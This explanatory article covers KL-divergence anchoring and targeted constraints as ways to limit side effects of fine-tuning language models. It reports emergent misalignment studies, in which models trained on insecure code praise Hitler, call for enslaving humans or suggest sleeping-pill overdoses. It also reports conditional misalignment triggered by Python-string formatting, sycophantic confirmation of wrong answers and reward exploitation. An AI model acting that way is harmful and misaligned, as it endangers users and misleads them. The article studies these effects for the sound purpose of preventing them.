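# Targeted Constraints and KL Anchoring as Ways to Prevent Side Effects of Fine-Tuning

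## Side effects of fine-tuning and two ways to limit them

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further, usually on a small dataset, to change how it behaves. A company may want a chat model to write in its house style, follow its refund policy or turn down fewer harmless requests. Fine-tuning often makes the intended change but also causes unintended ones, some of which go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. Researchers limit these side effects in two broad ways. KL anchoring penalizes or limits any difference between the model's outputs and those of an earlier, frozen copy. Targeted constraints restrict only chosen quantities, such as the share of requests the model refuses.

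### What fine-tuning changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of response *y* to prompt *x* is usually written π(*y*|*x*). The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, calls π the "policy". A claim about a model's behavior is a claim about these probabilities, because a hundred responses sampled from the same prompt may include a few that look nothing like the rest.

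Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with example responses, and training makes those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that these methods can move a model too far from the strong general model produced by the previous stage of training. The reference model is that earlier model, frozen and kept for comparison.

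Plain fine-tuning of either kind involves only the prompts in the training set. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes one response more likely also shifts its responses to prompts outside the training set. A side effect is an unintended change in behavior caused by fine-tuning. Some are merely odd, as when OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites a case in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave more generally as if it belonged to the 19th century.

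Training data that looks harmless can also have unwanted side effects. In *Selective Generalization*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems, in some of which users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model only saw examples of agreement. The model got better at math, but it also confirmed wrong answers more often, including ones about capital cities and medicine, even when it had shown that it knew the right answer.

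### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect was discovered by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 simple programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers called for the enslavement of humans or praised Hitler. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, reports that the model suggested a large dose of sleeping pills as a cure for boredom.

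The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The two rates differ only because of the choice of questions. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

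The researchers used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. Evans (2025), one of the researchers, reports in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that training on secure code caused no misalignment, and that training on examples where the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason caused essentially none. The insecure-code model also still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training as a "jailbroken" model does.

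Later work reproduced the result in other models and with other data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that training on incorrect advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente trained four models on the original secure and insecure code. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment.

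| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In the two OpenAI models, the harmful content explains the whole drop. The Qwen models also dropped after training on secure code, and in Qwen3 that drop was about a third the size of the one from insecure code, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that emergent misalignment may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training put in place. The content of the data still seems to matter more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that training on harmful medical advice made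 two models less aligned on questions of self-interest, and that the effect grew with the harmful share of the data, while correct advice did not make them less aligned.

Costa and Vicente also gave their models 228 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and found no statistically detectable loss of accuracy after insecure-code training. The sample is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. Even so, a developer who tracked only test scores would have had little reason to worry about any of these models.

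Evans tentatively suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write insecure code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. A model that was malicious only on coding prompts would fit the data equally well, but every example in the dataset shows bad behavior, and nothing in training pulls the model back toward good behavior on other prompts. Both remedies add some pull in that direction.

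### Measuring change: KL divergence and moments

Anchoring needs a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Suppose a reference model refuses a certain request 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model refuses it 20% of the time. With only two outcomes, refusing and answering, the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is

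$$0.20 \ln \frac{0.20}{0.01} + 0.80 \ln \frac{0.80}{0.99} \approx 0.60 - 0.17 = 0.43 \text{ nats.}$$

The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the reference model as *P* and the fine-tuned model as *Q*, the same change comes to about 0.18 nats. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that putting the fine-tuned model first measures whether it has moved into responses that are unlikely under the reference model, while putting the reference model first measures whether the fine-tuned model still produces responses that used to be likely. The figure with the fine-tuned model first is larger here because refusals were rare and became common. Both figures treat all refusals as one outcome and all answers as another. The divergence over complete responses is at least as large, because it also counts changes in wording and content within each group.

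KL divergence measures the size of a change but doesn't show what kind of change it is. Costa and Vicente had their models play 100 characters and rate the statements of a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, the models' ratings diverged from those of the original models by an average of 2.03 bits (about 1.4 nats), compared with about 0.4 nats after training on secure code. The researchers needed histograms to see that the ratings had clustered at the two ends of the scale.

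Targeted constraints are stated in terms of features and moments. A feature is a function that assigns a number to each response, for instance 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if it is not. A moment is the average of a feature over the model's outputs, so the moment of the refusal feature is the refusal rate. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the example of a model whose texts should all be about sports and half of whose texts should mention a female character, so the two moments must equal 1.0 and 0.5. If two models have zero KL divergence on a prompt, all their moments on that prompt are equal. Matching one moment does not imply zero KL divergence, because two models can refuse at the same rate and otherwise respond very differently.

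### A price or a limit

A training procedure can use either kind of measurement in two ways. The first is to penalize change. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes a version for supervised fine-tuning that adds the KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the training loss. With β at 0.1, moving the model further reduces the total loss as long as another nat of divergence lowers the task loss by more than 0.1. How far the model moves therefore depends on the data, and the developer finds out only after training.

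A constraint in the strict sense sets a limit, such as no more than half a nat of divergence or a refusal rate between 1% and 3%. Changes within the limit are not penalized, and no gain on the task justifies exceeding it. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* compares fine-tuning methods by giving each the same KL budget, which is the total divergence from the reference model that training allows. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) is less strict and clips the training objective to discourage excessive updates. Some algorithms combine limits and penalties through a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the model violates the limit and falls while it is within it. The term "targeted constraint" covers both limits and penalties, as long as they act on a chosen quantity.

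### Which inputs, and which properties

A method can be broad or narrow both in the inputs on which it constrains the model and in the properties of the outputs it preserves. People often call anchoring broad and targeted constraints narrow without distinguishing the two.

Azarbal and colleagues, for example, trained a model on harmful medical advice while applying a full KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. These examples were their proxy alignment data, a small set that stands in for all the good behavior they wanted to preserve. The penalty constrained every aspect of the output on those prompts, including the choice of each word, but did not directly constrain the output on any others. A penalty on the refusal rate across a million varied user requests would instead constrain one property of the output across far more inputs.

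Developers therefore have to choose their anchor prompts, the prompts on which they measure divergence. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) measures it on the fine-tuning data. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) anchors the model to the original only on selected problems and trains it without this constraint on the rest.

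The choice matters because a model can behave well on one set of prompts and badly on another. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had no prior training as an assistant, on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 5.6% of the time when the chat format presented it as a second user, and 58.2% of the time when the format presented it as an assistant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

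Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts that ask for the same kind of work as the fine-tuning data, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same subject. Anchor prompts that match the data only in subject could therefore miss many of the prompts to which misalignment spreads.

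The main methods fall into this scheme as follows:

- KL anchoring holds every property of the output, on whichever anchor prompts the developer picks.
- Moment matching, as Khalifa and colleagues practice it, fixes the averages of chosen features over everything the model writes and otherwise stays as close to the original model as those averages permit.
- Constrained RL keeps the average of a measured cost, such as the rate of toxic replies, under a limit on the prompts used in training.
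- A loss aimed at one behavior, for example a loss on the first token of a response, where many refusals begin, holds that behavior on the prompts the loss covers.
- Feature-space regularization holds the model's internal activations, rather than its outputs, near their original values on the training data.
- Preventive steering adds an undesirable trait to the activations during training, so that the parameters have less reason to acquire it, and thus guards one trait on the training prompts.
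- Inoculation prompting has the same aim and the same reach, but supplies the trait through an instruction to misbehave.
- Interleaving mixes examples of ordinary good behavior into the fine-tuning data and holds whatever those examples show, on prompts like theirs.
- Impact regularizers, which come from research on agents that act in an environment, hold the environment or the agent's future options near a baseline in the situations the agent meets.

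The choice between these methods depends on what a targeted constraint would miss and what a KL anchor would block. Hardly anyone fine-tuning a model on Python would think to limit its admiration for Hitler, and a limit on some other quantity might still let that admiration grow. A KL penalty discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. When Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach a model arithmetic in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning worked reasonably well, but the model failed to learn the task with the penalty.

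## How a KL penalty ties a model to its reference, and what it guarantees

### From melodies to human feedback

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where it describes a controller that maximizes reward while staying close to some default behavior. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. The researchers started with a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note, but its tunes wandered and repeated themselves. They trained a copy with reinforcement learning, using rules of music theory as the reward, and penalized the copy for diverging from a frozen version of the original. The rules captured only part of what makes a melody good, and the penalty preserved other things the network had learned from real music. People rated the new tunes more pleasing than the original network's. The method also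 raised the share of valid molecules produced by a network that writes chemical structures as strings of characters.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied the KL penalty to dialogue. It trained chatbots on recorded conversations, with rewards for signs of enjoyment such as positive sentiment and longer chats. Because the chatbots could not try out new replies during training, the algorithm tended to overestimate the reward for replies that the recordings hardly covered. The penalty kept the chatbots near replies that were likely under a pretrained model.

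Two months later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used the penalty on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. The penalty kept GPT-2's output varied and within the range where the learned reward was reliable. Because the labelers were there to judge style, the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

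The penalty then became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, though some developers have since dropped it. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that the recipe for the Chinese model GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Reasoning models mostly train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a math answer is correct, and these are harder to exploit than a learned reward. This removes only one reason for the penalty, because even a perfectly reliable math checker doesn't measure how training changes a model's medical advice.

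### The objective and its optimum

In its usual form, the method looks for the model π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of training prompts, *r* is the reward, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

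Without the second term, the best possible model would give all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

With the second term, the optimum has an exact formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by fixing a prompt and treating the probability of each response as a separate variable. The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

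$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for π(*y*) and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is an exponential tilt: it multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of a score and then renormalizes. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that it is the maximum by rewriting the objective. For a single prompt,

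$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So training with a KL penalty pulls the model toward π*, a distribution determined in advance by the reference model, the reward and β.

The formula gives two responses with the same reward the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. Any property unrelated to the reward therefore keeps its old frequency, while a property that tends to accompany high-reward responses becomes more common, even if nobody wanted it.

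This formula describes the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum on a task with a known reward and found that their model was still well short of it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts.

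β alone gives little idea of how far the model will move. Suppose the reward is 1 for a behavior that the reference model shows once in 1,000 responses, and 0 for everything else. With β at 0.5, the optimal model shows the behavior 0.7% of the time. At 0.2 the rate is 13%, and the divergence is 0.5 nats. At 0.1 the rate is 96%, and the divergence is 6.4 nats. Halving the price from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the divergence more than twelve times as large.

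A KL penalty implies a loose limit on how far the trained model can diverge from the reference. If the trained model scores at least as well as the reference on the whole objective, including the penalty, its divergence is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit can be as high as 10 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β during training. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This makes the penalty work much like a KL budget.

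### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because the sum in its definition runs over every possible response. But a model writes one token at a time, and this breaks the problem into manageable pieces. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes the standard result that the divergence over complete responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text that the first model writes up to that point. In practice the computation goes as follows:

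1. Sample a response from the model in training.
2. Run the response through both models and record the probability that each gives to every token, given the tokens before it.
3. At each token, take the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's.
4. Add up these log ratios, multiply by β and subtract the result from the reward.

Suppose a customer-service model writes "Refunds take five days", with these made-up probabilities:

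| Token | Fine-tuned model | Reference model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| take | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| five | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| days | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The log ratios sum to 1.26, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.13 from the response's reward. Almost all of the penalty comes from the word "five", where the company's policy differs from the reference model's prediction. The penalty would be just as large if "five" were wrong.

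The sum for one response is a noisy estimate of the divergence. It is negative whenever the reference model assigns the response a higher probability than the fine-tuned model does, even though the true divergence is never below zero. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using the full next-token distributions that both models already produce. At each position they compute the exact divergence between the two distributions, instead of the log ratio for the sampled token alone. The estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, using this estimator in training made the results more consistent from run to run and more often gave the best reward for a given divergence.

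It is also easy to write a KL penalty that doesn't work. A programmer can put the log ratio into the reward, where it changes how strongly training reinforces the sampled response, or into the loss, where the software differentiates it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first option gives the correct gradient on average, while the second gives an average gradient of zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and the effects on different tokens cancel out. A developer who made this mistake could set β and see a KL curve in the logs, but the penalty would not hold the model near its reference. When Shah and colleagues trained two models on math problems with the log ratio in the loss, several settings of β also made training unstable.

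### The two directions of KL

The objective above uses reverse KL, which puts the fine-tuned model first. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's own responses, so anything the model has stopped writing never appears in the sample.

For example, suppose the reference model adds a useful warning to 1% of its answers to some question, and the fine-tuned model never does. Counting only whether the warning appears, reverse KL is 0.01 nats, which is too small to matter in almost all training runs. Forward KL, which puts the reference model first, is infinite because the fine-tuned model gives the warning zero probability while the reference model sometimes includes it.

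The opposite is true for new behavior. If a behavior rises from one response in a million to one in a hundred, reverse KL is about 0.08 nats and forward KL is about 0.01. Reverse KL is therefore better at preventing new bad habits, and forward KL is better at preserving good habits that are already rare.

Reverse and forward KL can differ greatly for the same change, so a KL budget means little unless its direction is given. For example, a system might draw *n* responses from the reference model and return the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the reverse KL of this system is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. The corresponding limit for forward KL, from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), is *n* − 1 − ln *n*, or about 992 nats.

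Some widely used code mixes the two directions of KL. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a different estimator, *ρ* − 1 − ln *ρ*, into the loss, where *ρ* is the reference model's probability of a token divided by the fine-tuned model's. This estimator is never negative, and its average is the reverse KL. But Shah and colleagues show that its gradient in the loss isn't the gradient of reverse KL over complete responses. Their formula for it works out to the gradient of forward KL at each token, measured on text from the fine-tuned model. Training with this version was stable in their experiments, so it restrains the model, but it penalizes different changes than the formula in most papers suggests.

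### Supervised fine-tuning and the choice of anchor prompts

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so the KL term joins the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative log probability that the model gives to each token of the example responses:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \beta \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t}) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t})\big)$$

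The first sum is over the fine-tuning examples (*x*, *y*), and the second is over anchor prompts and responses (*x*′, *y*′), which may be the same texts as the fine-tuning examples. This version uses forward KL, and others use reverse KL.

If the anchor texts are the fine-tuning examples themselves, the two terms compete at every token. With forward KL the best compromise is a weighted average,

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}} + \beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1 + \beta}$$

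where π<sub>data</sub> is the distribution of next tokens in the examples. With β at 0.1 the result is 91% data and 9% reference model. With β at 1 the two have equal weight, and the model learns the new behavior only halfway. On separate anchor prompts nothing competes with the penalty, and the best solution is to match the reference model exactly. One network may or may not be able to do that while also learning the task.

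The log-ratio shortcut assumes that the fine-tuned model wrote the text, but the examples here come from another source. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function in a common training library, warns that on such tokens the result no longer estimates either direction of KL. Comparing the full next-token distributions, as in the formula above, fixes this at each position, but the total still depends on who wrote the preceding text. If the reference model wrote the anchor responses, the sum estimates the forward KL over complete responses. If people wrote them, it measures how much the two models differ on human text, which may be a poor guide to what the fine-tuned model does after generating a few words of its own.

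The larger limitation is that the penalty is computed only on the anchor prompts. A model could match the reference perfectly on all of them and do anything on another prompt. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, some of the restraint carries over, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and the amount has to be measured.

This affects reinforcement learning too, since the penalty usually applies to the training prompts. If a model trains only on math problems, the penalty anchors it only on those problems. The KL curve may stay low and steady throughout training, but it doesn't directly show how the model now answers a question about medication.

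### What a KL budget implies for any behavior

On the anchor prompts, however, a KL budget does give a guarantee, and it applies to behaviors that nobody has thought of.

Take any behavior *A* that a response either shows or doesn't, such as refusing, praising a dictator or recommending a drug overdose. Let *q* be the probability that the reference model shows it on some prompt, and *p* the probability that the fine-tuned model does. In general form, the two-outcome divergence from the earlier refusal example is

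$$d(p \parallel q) = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows exactly how this relates to the full divergence. For a response in *A*, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is *p*/*q* times the ratio of their probabilities within *A*. The same holds outside *A*, with 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. Taking logarithms and averaging over the fine-tuned model's responses gives

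$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = d(p \parallel q) + p\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref},A}) + (1-p)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\bar A} \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref},\bar A})$$

where the subscripts restrict each model to responses that show the behavior (*A*) or don't (*Ā*). The last two terms are never negative, so

$$d(p \parallel q) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

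This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Summarizing two distributions in the same way can never make them easier to tell apart, and sorting responses into "shows the behavior" and "doesn't" is one such summary.

Solving for the largest possible *p* gives a cap on how common the behavior can become:

| KL budget (nats) | Reference rate 1 in 100 | Reference rate 1 in 1,000 | Reference rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
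|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 22% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | no cap | 80% | 41% |
| No cap from | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The last row is ln(1/*q*), the smallest KL divergence from the reference at which a behavior happens every time. For a behavior that the reference produces 1 time in 1,000, that is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the KL budget is at least that large, the inequality allows the behavior at any rate.

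Even the small budgets permit changes that would worry most developers. At 0.1 nats, a behavior that used to appear once in 1,000 responses could appear in about 4% of them, which would raise the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 responses from about 10% to about 98%. Extreme rarity gives only limited protection, since at 1 nat a one-in-a-million behavior could still reach almost 10%.

A model can reach these worst-case caps. The inequality becomes an equality when fine-tuning changes how often the behavior occurs and nothing else about the responses. Any other change, even in punctuation, uses up part of the KL budget and lowers the cap.

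The table is for reverse KL. A forward KL budget gives weaker protection against a rare behavior becoming common. A one-in-1,000 behavior can rise to about 10% with a budget of 0.1 nats, and to about 64% with 1 nat. But under any finite forward KL budget, a behavior that the reference model sometimes shows cannot disappear completely.

The guarantee covers every behavior that one could check in a response, but the limits it sets depend on the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference model that learned to imitate a trusted person but whose predictions are uncertain in unusual situations. Because the model can't rule out strange actions, it gives them some probability, which an optimizer can exploit. The paper sums up ordinary KL anchoring as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It recommends a pessimistic reference model, which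 gives an action a low probability if there is a reasonable chance that the trusted person would never take it, and which asks for help when too few options remain. This requires continued human oversight, and there may be no useful model that stays close to such a cautious reference.

### Averages over prompts and totals over tokens

Two details of how people report KL can make a budget look tighter than it is.

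The first is averaging over prompts, which Amini and colleagues describe as the usual practice for models that respond to prompts. The table still holds for the average, so with 0.1 nats a one-in-1,000 behavior can reach at most about 4% of responses across all anchor prompts. But the change may be concentrated in a few prompts. A model could match the reference exactly on 99% of the prompts and diverge by 10 nats on the remaining 1%. It could then show the behavior every time on those prompts, while the overall rate rose only to about 1.1%. Conditional misalignment is concentrated in this way. If only a few anchor prompts ask for Python strings, the format that brought out misaligned answers for Dubiński and colleagues, the change on those prompts would barely affect an average over all the prompts.

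Response length also matters, because the inequality concerns the divergence over a complete response, which adds up over tokens. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At that divergence, the inequality no longer limits how often the model can show any behavior that the reference model shows more than once in about 22,000 responses.

KL budgets have often been large in practice. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write continuations of about 24 tokens, aiming for 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded training runs that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. If that limit is in nats, it caps how common a behavior can become only when the reference model's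 rate is below about one in 485 million. Limits like these may work well for detecting broken training runs, but they give almost no information about whether a particular bad behavior has become common.

### Paying for the change that was wanted

The inequality also works in reverse, as a minimum price for any intended change. To raise a behavior from 0.1% to 90% of responses costs at least

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 6.12 - 0.23 = 5.9 \text{ nats.}$$

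*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same calculation to mathematical reasoning, where the behavior is a correct solution to a problem that the reference model rarely solves. Smaller changes in behavior can require much less KL divergence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) examines how large a KL budget a model needs to reverse its preference between two options. Reaching an even split takes about half a nat if the reference model picks one option 90% of the time, and about 2.8 nats if it picks that option 99.9% of the time.

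A developer who wants the change from 0.1% to 90% must therefore allow at least 5.9 nats. The same allowance would let an unwanted behavior rise from 0.1% to 90%. The formula contains only the two probabilities, so the result is the same whether the behavior is writing a correct proof or recommending an overdose.

Wanted and unwanted changes draw on the same KL budget. If reaching 90% uses the whole budget of 5.9 nats, the model can't change its responses in other ways, and the responses that show the wanted behavior must look just like the reference model's rare examples of it. This prevents harm only if those examples were harmless. If half of them also contained bad advice, about 45% of the fine-tuned model's responses would contain it too, with no increase in KL. In practice the budget has to be somewhat larger than the minimum, since training rarely reaches a goal with the least possible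 KL.

KL anchoring can separate wanted from unwanted changes when they occur on different prompts. A company that wants new answers about refunds can leave refund questions out of the anchor set and keep the model within 0.1 nats of the reference on everything else. It then has to worry about side effects in the refund answers themselves and on prompts that the anchor set doesn't represent.

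## What KL anchoring prevents in practice and what gets past it

In experiments on prompts outside the anchor set, a model that stays close to its reference model usually keeps more of its other abilities and habits. KL anchoring is much less reliable when the reward is wrong.

### Forgetting and distance from the reference model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why reinforcement learning (RL) seems to damage a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model, separately on math problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and used no KL penalty in the RL runs. They measured forgetting in the language models by the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering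 common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and in the robot model by how much worse it got at opening and closing drawers.

As the models got better at the new task, their scores on old tasks barely moved with RL but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, where even small gains in math came with a sharp drop in the old scores. The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence between the reference model and the fine-tuned one, measured only on the new task. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. This is convenient for developers because they can measure KL on the training prompts without listing every ability they want to keep.

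The researchers also built a toy version in which a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network got at classifying pictures of clothing. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

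The toy task has many correct solutions at different distances from the reference. Suppose the reference network, given a 4, assigns 70% probability to "4", 20% to "9" and 10% to "8". The nearest fully correct distribution in reverse KL drops the "9" and rescales the rest to 87.5% and 12.5%, which puts it 0.22 nats from the reference. Labeling every even digit "0" would be equally correct but much further away. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the nearest correct labels, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. This suggests that the choice of algorithm affects forgetting mainly through how far it moves the model.

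They argue that RL moves the model less because it learns from responses the model already produces. Lai and colleagues had instead credited RL's use of wrong answers as negative examples. On the chemistry task, an algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like standard RL, while one that learned from right and wrong answers from another source behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This result favors the first explanation, but it comes from one task.

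These experiments measured distance from the reference, and none tested a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues can't explain why a large change on the new task damages old abilities, and they don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models. Their benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and skill, so a forecast of little forgetting is weak evidence against emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente's insecure-code models, for example, became far less aligned without a detectable loss on MMLU.

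### Alignment drift with a KL penalty

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* tested a reverse KL penalty by fine-tuning two models with 3 billion parameters on example solutions to math or programming problems and applying the penalty on the same data. The researchers then measured 15 aspects of alignment that the penalty did not directly cover, including refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, agreement with users' mistaken opinions and willingness to accept correction.

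| β | Average drift (percentage points) | Shifted, out of 112 measurements | Equivalent to the original within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The remaining measurements were inconclusive. A penalty on math and programming text protected unrelated behavior, but it took a large β to halve the drift. At β = 0.05, the effect was small enough to be noise, since each configuration had only one training run. The study also doesn't report how well the penalized models learned their tasks, so some of the reduction in drift may be because they learned less.

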